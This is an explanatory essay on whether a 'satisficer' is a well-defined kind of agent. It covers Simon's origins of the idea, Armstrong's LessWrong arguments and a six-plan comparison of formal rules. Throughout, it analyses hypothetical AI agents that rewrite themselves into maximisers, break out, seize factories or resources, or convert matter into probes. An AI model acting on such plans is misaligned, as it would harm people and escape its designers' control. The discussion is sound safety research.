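# Is the satisficer a well-defined kind of agent?

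## What a satisficer is meant to be

In decision theory, the study of how agents choose or ought to choose, a satisficer is an agent that looks for a result that is good enough rather than the best one. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. The idea began in the 1950s as a description of how people with little time and knowledge make decisions. Half a century later, researchers worried about very capable artificial intelligence (AI) took it up because a machine that stops at a good enough result sounded less dangerous than one that keeps seeking a better one. They have since disagreed about whether the word names a definite kind of agent, and about whether such an agent would be safe.

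### Plans, utility and maximisers

A plan is a course of action open to an agent, and a plan may lead to several outcomes, each with some probability. A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes that count as better. The expected utility of a plan is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(plan) = P(outcome 1) × U(outcome 1) + P(outcome 2) × U(outcome 2) + …

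Suppose an agent's utility function counts paperclips, the stock example of an arbitrary goal in writing on AI safety. The agent has three plans. It can bend six paperclips by hand, with no risk of failure. It can run a small machine that has a 90% chance of making ten paperclips and otherwise jams and makes none. Or it can seize the factory next door, which has a 50% chance of yielding 1,000 paperclips and otherwise yields none. The expected utilities are 6 for working by hand, 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the machine and 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 for the factory.

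A maximiser is an agent that chooses the plan with the highest expected utility, so it seizes the factory. The even chance of ending up with nothing does not deter it, and the loss to the factory's owners does not matter to it because its utility function counts only paperclips. If a fourth plan with an expected utility of 501 became available, the maximiser would switch to that.

A satisficer counts a plan or outcome as good enough if it reaches a threshold. With the threshold at 9, bending paperclips by hand falls short, but the machine passes, and so does seizing the factory.

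### Simon's limited chooser

The idea comes from Herbert Simon, an American scholar of organisations. *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), his lecture for the Nobel memorial prize in economics, traces it to a puzzle he met in 1934–35 while studying Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran together. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on what the playgrounds were for, yet they constantly quarrelled over how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to textbook economics, they should have moved money from one to the other until the last dollar spent on each brought the same return. They couldn't, because nobody could measure what a dollar spent on either produced. The two men also had different ideas of what they were producing, since one saw a green oasis in a grey city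 and the other a place where children played together under adult guidance.

Two decades later, Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, set out what the economists' rational chooser would need to maximise. The chooser must know the possible outcomes of each alternative, attach a definite value to every outcome, rank them all consistently and, to maximise expected value, know their probabilities. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such computations when a choice has any complexity, and he looked for something they could perform.

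Simon's main simplification was to reduce the scale of values to two grades, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, separated by what psychologists call the aspiration level. The chooser first picks out a set of outcomes that are all satisfactory, then looks for an alternative whose possible outcomes all fall inside that set. Simon's example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. One can object that $16,000 and $25,000 are both very satisfactory prices, yet any sane seller prefers $25,000. One of Simon's replies was that the seller may never have both offers at the same time, because offers can arrive one by one and he must accept or refuse each before he sees the next.

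Satisficing can save a great deal of effort. Simon estimated that sixteen chess moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. He tried his procedure on two middle-game positions, looking for a move that led to clearly won positions instead of scoring every position on a fine scale. He had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play for each.

A 1956 sequel shifted the focus from the chooser to its environment and introduced the word "satisfice". The 1978 lecture gives the short definition that most people now have in mind. The chooser forms an aspiration about how good an alternative it should find, then stops searching and takes the first one it finds that meets that aspiration.

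On this account, a satisficer stops searching when it finds an alternative that meets its aspiration level. Simon's definition doesn't address how that alternative affects everyone else, because he wanted to show "how choice could actually be made with reasonable amounts of calculation". Nor did he treat modest ambition as a virtue. Aspirations rise when good alternatives are plentiful and fall when they are scarce, and he thought that in the long run a chooser who kept adjusting them might even do as well as an optimal one, once the effort of searching was counted. In the 1955 paper, Simon suggested that definitions of this kind might help in designing and using computers, but the difficulty he had in mind was that some problems were far too big for any existing or prospective computer. He was describing how limited choosers cope, and did not offer satisficing as a safety property.

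### Why it appealed to people worried about AI

Later interest in satisficers came from the opposite fear, that a machine might be too good at getting what its utility function rewards. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) write in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that many goals one might give an AI could become dangerous if the AI became superintelligent or otherwise powerful. The paperclip maximiser above is a toy example, since its goal is harmless in a weak agent but alarming in one that can take over factories.

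Stuart Armstrong, the first of those two authors and then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had earlier explained briefly why a satisficer looks attractive by comparison. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), he imagined an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips and whose target is an expected utility of 9. The agent will be content once it is 90% sure that it has built ten paperclips, because 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it has no need to turn the rest of the universe into paperclips.

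A second attraction is that a satisficer doesn't need to keep counting the paperclips it has. An obvious way to limit a maximiser is to give it a capped utility, which stops rising at some level, say at ten paperclips. Such an agent gains nothing from an eleventh paperclip, but if it has built ten and is only 99% sure that there are ten, a recount would slightly raise its expected utility, so it recounts. It can then recount again, or build a better instrument for counting, and each step makes it slightly more certain. An agent that is content with an expected utility of 9 doesn't need to recount.

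Armstrong told this story in order to attack it, and the rest of his post argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself could easily reach its target by becoming a maximiser. Still, his opening paragraph is a fair account of the hope, which differs from Simon's idea in both the reason for settling and the test for what is satisfactory. Simon's chooser settles for a satisfactory option because it cannot find the best one, whereas a powerful AI is meant to settle even if it could easily find the best. Simon's 1955 procedure also requires an alternative whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, so if nine paperclips were the satisfactory minimum, a plan with one chance in ten of producing none would fail. The same plan passes Armstrong's test because his satisficer judges it by its average outcome.

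### Four promises, one threshold

People who find satisficers reassuring usually have more in mind than a target number. Armstrong (2015), in *Defining a limited satisficer*, described the intuitive picture, and together with the contentment of the 2011 example it comes to four promises:

1. The agent stops when it has enough.
2. It spends the least effort that will get it there.
3. It leaves the rest of the world alone, as far as it can.
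4. If it could succeed only by causing great disruption, it gives up.

This is roughly how one would describe a sensible employee whose boss has asked for some paperclips. Armstrong contrasted this picture with what he called the standard notation, in which a satisficer is an agent with a utility function and a threshold. The threshold defines what counts as enough, and therefore when the agent is supposed to stop, but it doesn't cover effort, side effects or giving up.

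A reader who replied to Armstrong's 2015 post gave the example of an agent that has to keep a room at the right level of light. If the room is too bright, the agent can darken it by adjusting the curtains, launching a satellite to block the sun, or sending a mission to destroy the sun. The reader suggested making the agent consider its options roughly in order of effort and harm to others, so that it would reach the curtains long before the other two. That may be a good idea, but the ordering is an addition to the threshold, and someone has to specify it.

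The promise that a satisficer will give up is the least well supported. If the small machine in the three-plan example breaks for good, working by hand yields 6 paperclips, which is below the threshold of 9, and seizing the factory yields 500. The violent plan is then the only one that is good enough, so an agent that must reach 9 if it can will seize the factory. The sensible employee would deliver six paperclips and apologize. Simon's chooser might do the same, since his theory lets the aspiration level fall when satisfactory alternatives are hard to find. But his 1955 paper also allows for a more persistent organism, which responds to failure mainly by widening the range of alternatives it considers. Which of these an agent does depends on a further rule about how it adjusts, which a threshold alone does not include.

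Armstrong and Levinstein treated side effects as a separate problem. They set out to define "low impact" as a general concept, so that a powerful AI would not change the world extensively even if someone gave it a simple or dangerous goal.

### Three ways to be badly defined

Complaints that the satisficer "isn't well defined" go back at least to the replies under Armstrong's 2011 post, and in March 2015 Armstrong himself argued that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined. The phrase "isn't well defined" covers three different faults.

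Ambiguity means that the informal description matches several different formal rules. For example, "the biggest country in the world" could mean Russia, by area, or India, by population. Both measures are exact, but the phrase doesn't specify which one to use. LessWrong, the forum where Armstrong published his posts, has a similarly ambiguous definition of a satisficer as an agent that aims to reach a set level of utility rather than to maximise it. That fits an expected-utility satisficer, which may take any plan whose expected utility reaches the threshold. Many readers would say that it also fits a maximiser with a capped utility, and one of them argued at length with Armstrong that satisfaction belongs inside the utility function. Armstrong replied that there were two versions, that he and his critic agreed on how each would behave, and that they disagreed only about the word. Simon also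 used the term broadly in his 1978 lecture, applying it both to finding a satisfactory solution for a realistic model of the world and to finding the optimal solution for a simplified one.

Indeterminacy means that a precise rule permits many different actions and does not determine which one to take. A traveller can obey the rule "Be at the station before nine" by arriving at 8.55 or by sleeping on the platform. Simon noted that his own procedure guarantees neither that a satisfactory alternative exists nor that there is only one. The house seller takes the first adequate offer, so the order in which buyers turn up settles his choice. But Simon conceded that a chess player's choice among several winning moves would be very hard to predict, since no theory gives the order in which a player examines moves. A maximiser can also face a tie, as somebody pointed out in the 2011 discussion, but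 only when two plans are exactly equal at the top, which is rare in practice. A satisficer with a low threshold normally has several acceptable plans.

Mismatch means that a precise rule lacks the properties that its informal description led people to expect. For example, a pass mark of 50% is an exact rule that settles every exam result. But an employer would be wrong to assume that everyone who passed knows something about each topic on the syllabus, because a candidate can pass with half the paper blank. The broken machine is also a mismatch, because the threshold of 9 was precise but the agent that obeyed it did something no one would expect of a "satisficer".

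Each of these faults has to be considered separately when asking whether a satisficer is well defined, because fixing one can leave the others. An engineer can remove the ambiguity by writing down a single rule, for instance that any plan with an expected utility of at least 9 is acceptable. If the machine is working, two plans still meet that rule. The engineer can then remove the indeterminacy by adding a tie-breaking rule, which chooses between plans that are all good enough. Choosing alphabetically would completely define the agent's behaviour, but the agent would then seize the factory, because "factory" comes before "machine".

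## The argument that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined

The alphabetical rule had only two acceptable plans to choose between, the machine and the factory. On 5 March 2015, Stuart Armstrong posted an example on LessWrong in which the supply of acceptable plans is practically endless, and most of what they contain has nothing to do with the agent's goal. The forum's *Satisficer* tag page lists the post as *Satisficers' undefined behaviour*. On the same day Armstrong published *New(ish) AI control ideas* (2015), an index of sixteen of his ideas for making AI safe. It lists stock replies used to dismiss such ideas, including "It's not well defined", and it also contains the maxim "if you want something, you have to define it, then code it".

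In 2011 Armstrong warned that a satisficer able to rewrite itself may turn into a maximiser. By 2015 he thought the real problem was that people imagine a satisficer as an agent that does the minimum required to reach its goal, but never specify what "minimum required" means.

### The button and the minute before it

Armstrong gives his agent, A, a deliberately silly utility function. A's utility rises with the square of the number of paperclips it builds. After 10¹⁰⁰ paperclips it also earns an extra reward that grows exponentially, and from 10¹⁰⁰⁰ onwards that reward grows only logarithmically. Beyond 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ paperclips, human frowns also add to its utility, although Armstrong divides the number of frowns by a number far too large to write out. He also adds a joke exception about dust specks.

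A's threshold is an expected utility of 0.5. In one minute it will be able to press a button that creates a single paperclip. On the simplest reading of "quadratic", one paperclip gives a utility of 1² = 1, so pressing the button exceeds the threshold. Even a button that worked only half the time would meet it, since 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

The function's strange values for very large numbers of paperclips don't affect that sum. A maximiser would have to consider them because they include the largest utilities, whereas A reaches its threshold with its first paperclip. But they still affect which plans are acceptable. Suppose that a plan never touches the button and has one chance in 10²⁰⁰ of making 10¹⁰⁰ paperclips, an outcome with utility 10²⁰⁰. The plan's expected utility is 10⁻²⁰⁰ × 10²⁰⁰ = 1, the same as pressing the button, so A may take it.

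Armstrong then lists things A could do in the minute before it presses the button. It could turn itself into a maximiser of its own utility function, which would still press the button, or into a maximiser of a quite different function v. It could rewrite itself as an agent dedicated only to pressing the button. It could break out, send another agent to transform the universe into cream cheese, and then press the button. Or it could write a giant piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, force people on Reddit to come up with creative ways of pressing the button, and use the best one.

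The argument has five steps:

1. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches its threshold.
2. Pressing the button reaches A's threshold.
3. If A does something else as well, the plan remains acceptable as long as A is still likely enough to press the button.
4. The things A could add range from the harmless to the catastrophic.
5. Above the threshold, the rule favours no plan over any other.

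So the utility function and the threshold together do not determine what A will do. Armstrong concluded that satisficers are "un(der)defined", and that a designer who wants one to behave in a particular way, such as having minimal impact, has to build that in.

The first step is a stipulation, and some of Armstrong's critics reject it. The third permits more plans than one might expect. If the button is certain to work, A can accept up to an even chance of never pressing it. An escape attempt with a 40% risk that somebody switches A off before the minute is up still has an expected utility of 0.6. The last step needs careful wording, because A's utility function does rank the acceptable plans, some of which yield far more paperclips, but a satisficer doesn't use that ranking once a plan has passed.

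### Would a maximiser of v press the button?

Turning into a v-maximiser is acceptable only if the v-maximiser would press the button. Armstrong suggested that this is easy to arrange because, for any v, either a maximiser of v or a maximiser of minus v will generally press. He gave no proof, but presumably he reasoned that an extra paperclip must either raise or lower v, so the maximiser of v would press in the first case and the maximiser of minus v in the second.

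This would be right if each agent could only press or not press, with everything else held fixed. One option would then lead to at least as much v as the other, so at least one of the two agents would be willing to press. But pressing can take time that an agent would otherwise spend changing v. Let v be the water level in a lake at the end of the day. One agent wants the level as high as possible and pumps water in, and the other wants it as low as possible and pumps water out. Suppose that either could shift the level by 10 centimetres if it pumped all day, but by only 9 if it stopped to press a button. The first agent prefers +10 to +9 and the second prefers −10 to −9, so neither presses.

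The same thing can happen with any act that uses up something both agents need. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model agents that spend and gather resources, and observe that resources can only widen an agent's freedom of action. This holds for almost any goal, so it holds for most goals and their opposites. An act that uses time or energy and gives nothing useful back narrows the range of what an agent can achieve at both ends, so both maximisers have reason to avoid it.

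So Armstrong's claim is false as a general rule, but his argument doesn't depend on it. A can adopt the plan "press the button, then become a maximiser of v". The paperclip is made before A's goal changes, so the plan has an expected utility of at least 1 whatever v is. It doesn't matter if the v-maximiser later melts the paperclip down, because A's utility depends on how many paperclips it builds, not on how many survive. If only surviving paperclips counted, the plan would have to include sparing this one. For every goal that anyone could write down, then, A has an acceptable plan that makes one paperclip and then pursues the goal without limit.

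### What the design permits and what the agent will do

Armstrong showed that A's design permits the cream cheese, but this doesn't make it likely that A will do anything odd. "Press the button and do nothing else" is also an acceptable plan, and Armstrong's argument would still hold if somebody built A and saw it wait for a minute and then press the button.

*Mild optimization*, a LessWrong wiki page about AI that does its job without overdoing it, makes the same distinction. In its example, an AI has to paint one car pink. The utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, and the AI may carry out any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. The page notes that this rule permits a mild plan, but also permits one that makes a pink car 99.999999% certain, however extreme its methods. It then comes closer to predicting what the AI would do, remarking that at many points inside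 a planning program, taking the highest-ranking solution would be just as easy as taking a random high-ranking one. If that is right, we can't count on every step of a satisficer's reasoning being mild. But the remark concerns only how easy a maximising step would be, not how often a satisficer would take one.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares show what a real prediction would require by studying a maximiser in a world of several regions, one of which its utility function ignores. People might live in that region. Some regions offer what they call a cheap lunch, a course of action that yields more resources than it uses, as solar panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. They prove that if a cheap lunch is compatible with one of the agent's best strategies, then at least one best strategy takes it. They also prove that if the extra resources would let the agent do better than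 it ever could without them, then every best strategy takes resources from the ignored region.

An observer who doesn't know how the agent breaks ties can predict its behaviour only from the second kind of result. Armstrong's argument is of the first kind. In the button example, pressing the button is enough to reach the threshold, so no other act belongs to every acceptable plan, and no result of the second kind can be proved about any of his strange acts. A satisficer is bound to do harm only when it must reach its threshold and has no harmless way to do so, as when the broken paperclip machine left only the factory.

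Predicting what A will do therefore requires a further premise about how it searches or breaks ties. A commenter under *Defining a limited satisficer* gave the simplest version, in which a satisficer has a function for scoring solutions, a threshold and a proposal sequence, which is the order in which it considers solutions. It takes the first solution that passes the threshold. Together, these three things determine what it will choose, or the probability of each choice if the sequence is partly random. A is harmless if "press the button" comes first in the sequence, but not if "become a maximiser, then press" does, even though its utility function and threshold are the same in both cases.

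People who expect a satisficer to behave quietly also rely on a premise of this sort, which another commenter identified as the tacit assumption that messing with the outside world takes effort. For an ordinary machine, making ten paperclips and killing all humans is far more work than just making ten paperclips, so one expects the search to find the quiet plan first. For a very powerful agent the difference might be small, and it might take whichever plan came up first. A geometrical comparison in the same discussion helps explain why. Suppose someone has to choose a shape in ten dimensions and only the size of its shadow on a flat surface counts. Even requiring the largest possible shadow may leave a lot of freedom in the dimensions that don't affect it, and accepting a nearly largest one leaves more. Armstrong agreed that this was the problem, and said it was why he wanted to penalise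 additions like "and kill all humans" directly.

The assumption about effort seems reasonable for a weak program with a narrow set of actions. It becomes less reasonable as the agent becomes more capable, but the proposal was supposed to make very capable agents safe.

### Ties, effort and motives

A commenter on Armstrong's 2011 post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, noticed the gap before Armstrong did. The commenter remarked that a satisficing agent isn't well defined and asked what happens when it has two ways of satisfying its goals. The commenter thought a good enough answer might make a safe satisficer possible.

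The first response, that maximisers have the same problem, is somewhat stronger than the reply to it suggested, because exact ties may not be so rare for them. If a maximiser can rearrange a part of the world that its utility function ignores, without gaining or losing utility, then rearranging that part and leaving it alone are exactly tied. Benson-Tilsen and Soares allow for many best strategies in their model and don't specify which one the agent chooses. Still, when the threshold is within reach, a satisficer may choose any plan that a maximiser could, as well as any other plan that meets the threshold.

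The person who had raised the point about maximisers then suggested that one usually wants satisfaction quickly, which would settle most of the ties. The reply was "Then state that", with the added point that such an agent is also a maximiser, because it maximises the speed at which it is satisfied. Under that rule, A would press the button as soon as it could, and might also push aside anything that threatened to delay it.

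Another exchange under the 2011 post shows how easily people supply a tie-breaking rule without noticing. A commenter imagined a satisficer with a threshold of 9 expected paperclips, choosing between a certain 20 paperclips and a gamble with a 90% chance of an astronomical number and a 10% chance of none. The commenter wrote that it would definitely prefer the certain 20, but both options meet the threshold, so it is indifferent between them. The commenter then suggested that the agent would surely favour the option guaranteed to keep it satisfied. A reply pointed out that a satisficer has no motive to stay satisfied later. If a designer also required that its expected utility never fall below the threshold again, the agent could meet that requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off as soon as it was satisfied, because no new information would then arrive to lower its estimate.

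One reader of the 2015 post made a more basic objection, that Armstrong misuses the word "utility". The reader argued that an agent's utility, by definition, already takes all of its preferences into account. If A earned money for each paperclip, it would weigh the extra pay against a night off at the pub, and at some point it would stop work. On this view, a satisficer is an agent that puts a high value on saving time and avoiding hassle, so it does the minimum because doing more isn't worth it to the agent.

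This describes a definite agent, but it is a maximiser rather than a satisficer, because it stops when stopping is best, all things considered. *How to think about satisficing*, an article in *Philosophical Studies*, distinguishes the two in people. A person may aim at the best and still choose something less good because of a countervailing consideration, whereas a satisficer turns down the better option because the good enough one already gets her what she really wants. The worker who leaves for the pub is closer to the person who aims at the best.

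Subtracting a penalty for effort from A's utility also doesn't determine what A does if it goes on satisficing. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 for pressing the button and 0.4 for the cream cheese. Pressing alone then scores 0.99, and pressing with cream cheese scores 0.59. A maximiser of the new function would just press, but a satisficer with a threshold of 0.5 may do either. The designer would also have to decide which side effects to penalise and how much, since a penalty on A's own effort doesn't cover the harm A does to others. The designer would then be putting in the wanted behaviour deliberately, which Armstrong said would be necessary.

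A related suggestion was that resource use matters to any agent, even if its utility function doesn't mention it. The commenter had in mind the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued that capable systems with almost any goal would try to use resources efficiently. His argument holds for a maximiser, which can always use a saved resource to get a slightly better result. Once A has a plan that passes, though, saving resources gains it nothing, so it has no reason either to save or to waste them.

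The critic of the 2011 post who argued that satisfaction belongs inside the utility function compared Armstrong's satisficer to an honest man modelled as wanting as much money as possible but living under the rule of law, with the power to suspend the law whenever he likes. The critic argued that the agent would treat anything outside its utility function as an imposition and remove it if it could. This analogy assumes that the agent is already trying to maximise and that the threshold holds it back. If the threshold is instead part of how A chooses, A has no suppressed desire for more paperclips, but it still has to choose among the plans that meet the threshold.

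Probably the most natural reaction to Armstrong's list is to ask why A would do any of it. One commenter put this in terms of a job. If A liked writing Harry Potter fan fiction but needed its pay from the paperclip factory, it would do the minimum on paperclips and then write. Without some such liking, A would gain nothing from the fan fiction, which is a fair reason to doubt that it would write any. But it would gain nothing from sitting still either. People tend to treat inaction as a default that needs no motive, and a designer can make it the default with a tie-breaking rule, for instance by having A delete every step that doesn't help to reach the threshold. Such a rule might not remove everything on the list, since the people on Reddit are supposed to help with pressing the button, and turning into a maximiser is one way to make sure that the button gets pressed.

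The last reply accepts the indeterminacy but denies that it matters much, because a real satisficer runs on some algorithm, which an engineer can specify. A reader of the 2015 post cited the chess champion Emanuel Lasker's advice to look for a better move after seeing a good one. A satisficer takes the good move, and if there are several, its choice depends much more on how it searches than on the position on the board. An analyst can often work out the properties of the best solution from the problem alone, but must examine the program to know which good solution it will return. The same reader admitted that this may be a matter of perspective. A company that has to load its delivery trucks by tomorrow morning can run a rough search repeatedly overnight and see what plans it produces, but might never find the best one.

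This answer works well for delivery trucks. It is less reassuring when one of the possible results is the cream cheese, because running the program would then be an unsafe way to find out what it does. A satisficer defined by an algorithm also has that algorithm's faults. A commenter under *Defining a limited satisficer* listed several ways to build a satisficer, such as stopping at 90% of the maximum, stopping after a fixed number of steps, or continuing for as long as further search takes little effort. The commenter noted that all of these are optimisation procedures that stop early, and that they may keep some of the drawbacks of optimisers.

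### A hundred paperclips and a hundred cases of malaria

In the examples so far, the goal has been to make something, and an easy way of making it was available. A LessWrong user called jimrandomh, commenting under Armstrong's index post, pointed out that a satisficer's behaviour depends heavily on this. A satisficer that wants to make 100 paperclips and has access to a factory will probably make them in an unsurprising way, but one that wants to ensure that there are no more than 100 cases of malaria might turn all matter into space probes and send them to look for cases on other planets.

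Although both goals use the same number, an agent can confirm that it has a hundred paperclips by looking in one box, and nothing that happens elsewhere matters. To confirm that there are no more than a hundred malaria cases, it would have to check everywhere, because a 101st case in any place would break the limit. The malaria goal could also be met in a way nobody wants, by leaving no one alive to catch the disease.

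A threshold for probability would help with the space probes. If the agent needs to be only 95% sure that there are at most 100 cases, and it considers malaria on other planets very unlikely, it can stop after dealing with the Earth. The design then once again permits the probes but doesn't require them. If the agent has to be almost completely certain, every plan that leaves the other planets unsearched may fall short, in which case a satisficer that must meet its threshold has to send the probes. Even on Earth, few quiet plans would bring malaria down to 100 cases. With paperclips, one could at least hope that the search would find the easy plan first, but here there may be no easy plan.

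Jimrandomh also tried a milder goal, to reduce the number of malaria cases by at least 100. This requires a baseline, which could be the number of cases there would have been if nobody had switched the agent on. But without the agent, people might have built a different machine that reduced malaria as far as possible. The agent would then have to leave at least 100 fewer cases than that machine would have, which would again lead it to convert all atoms into space probes.

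## Formal definitions of satisficing compared on one example

So far the agent has mostly followed the rule of accepting any plan whose expected utility reaches the threshold. Other exact rules also fit the idea of aiming for a good enough result. Applying each rule to the same choice shows that they lead to different behaviour.

### Six plans

Suppose that an agent's utility, u, is the number of paperclips it makes, and that its threshold is 9. It can carry out one of six plans:

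- **Button:** press a button that makes ten paperclips with probability 0.9.
- **Inspect:** make ten paperclips and seize resources for endless checking and repairs, which raises the probability of having ten to 0.999.
- **Delegate:** build a maximiser, which makes 10¹² paperclips with probability 0.99.
- **Lottery:** take a gamble that yields 10¹⁰¹ paperclips with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰.
- **Button-plus:** press the button and also make an unrelated, irreversible change to the world.
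- **Nothing:** make no paperclips.

A plan that fails yields no paperclips. The numbers are invented, but Button, Inspect, Delegate and Lottery are based on situations that Armstrong and his readers discussed in 2011. Button-plus is a milder version of "make ten paperclips and kill all humans".

Each plan also has two more invented numbers, own effort and change to the world. Own effort counts only the work that the agent does itself, so it is low for Delegate, where the new maximiser does the rest. Change to the world counts everything that the plan alters, no matter who alters it.

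| Plan | E[u] | Chance of at least 9 | E[min(u, 9)] | Own effort | Change to the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 9 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 3 | 1 |
| Inspect | 9.99 | 0.999 | 8.991 | 50 | 20 |
| Delegate | 9.9 × 10¹¹ | 0.99 | 8.91 | 1 | 10⁶ |
| Lottery | 10 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2 | 2 |
| Button-plus | 9 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 4 | 10⁶ |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

E[u] stands for expected utility, and P stands for probability. E[min(u, 9)] is also an average, but any number of paperclips above nine counts as nine.

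A sensible employee would press the button and go home. Here is what the rules select:

| Rule | Formula | Plans selected | Fault in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser, for comparison | highest E[u] | Delegate | – |
| Good enough on average | E[u] ≥ 9 | all except Nothing | indeterminacy, mismatch |
| Likely enough to succeed | P(u ≥ 9) > 0.95 | Inspect, Delegate | indeterminacy, mismatch |
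| Likeliest to succeed | highest P(u ≥ 9) | Inspect | mismatch |
| Highest capped utility | highest E[min(u, 9)] | Inspect | mismatch |
| Least own effort | lowest effort with E[u] ≥ 9 | Delegate | mismatch |
| Least change to the world | lowest change with E[u] ≥ 9 | Button | none with these numbers |
| First acceptable plan | first plan found with E[u] ≥ 9 | depends on the search order | indeterminacy until someone fixes the order |

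One could reasonably call any of these rules except the maximiser's "satisficing", so the word is ambiguous. A formula removes the ambiguity, but only one of the formulas selects Button by itself.

### Good enough on average

The expected-utility satisficer is defined by the rule E[u] ≥ 9. The rule excludes Nothing and permits the other five plans, so it is precise but does not determine which of the five the agent chooses. The agent Armstrong described in 2011 did not need to recount its paperclips, because a 90% chance of ten was enough. But it is still allowed to recount them, since Inspect and Button both satisfy the rule.

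Lottery passes because its expected value is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ × 10¹⁰¹ = 10. A reader raised this gamble in the discussion of *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. Someone who had played it every second since the Big Bang would almost certainly never have won, yet the rule scores it above Button. This mismatch differs in kind from the dangerous ones. People expect a satisficer to get enough, even if they disagree about how it will behave on the way, but an agent that takes the gamble will in practice get nothing.

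Adding an upper limit rules out Delegate. The critic who wanted satisfaction inside the utility function proposed a version that scores an agent 1 if its expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. Delegate's expected number is far above 11, but Button, Inspect, Lottery and Button-plus are all within the range. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes agents that aim to make an expected quantity equal to a given target, rather than keep it within a range.

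A designer might instead set the threshold as a share of the highest expected utility available, say 90%. In this example Delegate has the highest, at 9.9 × 10¹¹, so a plan needs at least 8.91 × 10¹¹ to pass, and only Delegate does. The agent will accept up to 10% less than the maximum, but the most extreme plan on the list sets that maximum.

### Capping before or after averaging

The reader who described the lottery wrote Armstrong's rule as maximising min(E[u], 9), and suggested that E[min(u, 9)] was closer to what people mean by satisficing. The first expression averages the outcomes and then caps the average at nine, while the second caps each outcome at nine before averaging.

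The first definition averages before capping, so it gives Lottery min(10, 9) = 9, the highest possible score, and also gives Button 9. The second caps before averaging, so it gives Lottery 10⁻¹⁰⁰ × 9, which is practically zero, and Button 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The second score is lower whenever a plan mixes outcomes above nine with outcomes below nine, because capping first discards the surplus that would otherwise make up for the shortage.

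Under min(E[u], 9), every plan except Nothing scores exactly 9, so the agent faces a five-way tie. This is equivalent to the rule E[u] ≥ 9 as long as some plan reaches the threshold. If the threshold were 10¹³, no plan would satisfy the rule, and it would need a further provision for what the agent should do. An agent maximising min(E[u], 10¹³) would instead choose Delegate, because below the cap it ranks plans exactly as an ordinary maximiser does.

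Maximising E[min(u, 9)] breaks most of the ties. Inspect scores 8.991, Delegate 8.91, Button and Button-plus 8.1, and Lottery almost nothing, so the agent chooses Inspect. It still compares all the plans and takes the one with the highest score, so it is a maximiser with a different goal, under which ten paperclips are worth as much as 10¹². Once a plan would produce at least nine paperclips if all goes well, the agent can improve its score only by making failure less likely.

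Another way to write this goal is to give the agent a utility of 1 if it makes at least nine paperclips and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is then P(u ≥ 9), the chance of success. A commenter on the 2011 post pointed out that this utility function is well defined and that the agent is an ordinary maximiser of it. For the six plans, the result is the same as with the cap, because every plan yields either nothing or more than nine paperclips, so E[min(u, 9)] is nine times the chance of success.

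An agent that maximizes expected utility capped at nine paperclips and one that maximizes the chance of making at least nine can choose differently when a plan falls just short of nine. Suppose one plan is certain to make eight paperclips and another has an even chance of making ten or none. The expected capped utility is 8 for the safe plan and 4.5 for the gamble, so the first agent chooses the safe plan. The chance of reaching nine is 0 for the safe plan and 0.5 for the gamble, so the second agent chooses the gamble.

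A capped utility also differs from one that is only bounded. The critic under the 2011 post gave the example of an agent whose utility for n paperclips is n/(n + 1), which keeps rising with n but never reaches 1. Ten paperclips are worth 10/11, or about 0.909, and 10¹² are worth almost exactly 1. Inspect then scores 0.999 × 0.909, or about 0.908, and Delegate scores about 0.99, so the agent builds the maximiser even though its utility is bounded. The critic and Armstrong ended up calling this design a "bounded maximiser" and the capped one a "maximiser with cutoff", which is a special case of the first.

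One can also combine a cap with a threshold. If the utility stops rising at ten paperclips and the agent accepts any plan with E[min(u, 10)] ≥ 9, Button still passes with a score of 10 × 0.9 = 9, while Lottery fails with 10⁻⁹⁹. This rule excludes the useless Lottery and leaves the satisficer free not to improve on a plan that is good enough, but it also accepts Inspect, Delegate and Button-plus.

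The order of capping and averaging also matters for agents with several goals. In 2011 a commenter suggested that an agent with separate thresholds for two goals would be less likely to become a maximiser, because maximising one could ruin its chances of getting enough of the other. Someone proposed in reply that the two conditions E[U₁] > N₁ and E[U₂] > N₂ be replaced with the single condition E[U₃] > 0, where U₃ = min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂) is a combined utility.

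The reduction doesn't work as stated because it takes the minimum before the average. Suppose a coin toss yields either ten paperclips and no pins or ten pins and no paperclips, and the agent wants more than four of each on average. It expects five of each, so both original conditions hold. But whichever way the coin falls, the agent ends up four below the threshold for one of them, so U₃ is always −4 and the plan fails the combined condition. The combined condition is stricter, and somebody has to decide whether the agent should get enough of both on average or on the same occasion.

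The commenter hoped that a satisficer with thresholds for hundreds of things people care about would find it hard to wreck the rest. In the six-plan example, a second threshold for whatever Button-plus destroys would exclude that plan, but the designer would have to know in advance what to protect.

### Checking without end

The choice of Inspect doesn't depend on the exact number 0.999. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the general problem in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines an AI whose goal is to make at least one million paperclips. We would want it to build a factory, make a million and stop. But a sensible reasoner is never completely certain that it has succeeded, because its senses or memory might be wrong. The AI can reduce the remaining doubt by making more paperclips, without giving up anything it values, so it keeps making them.

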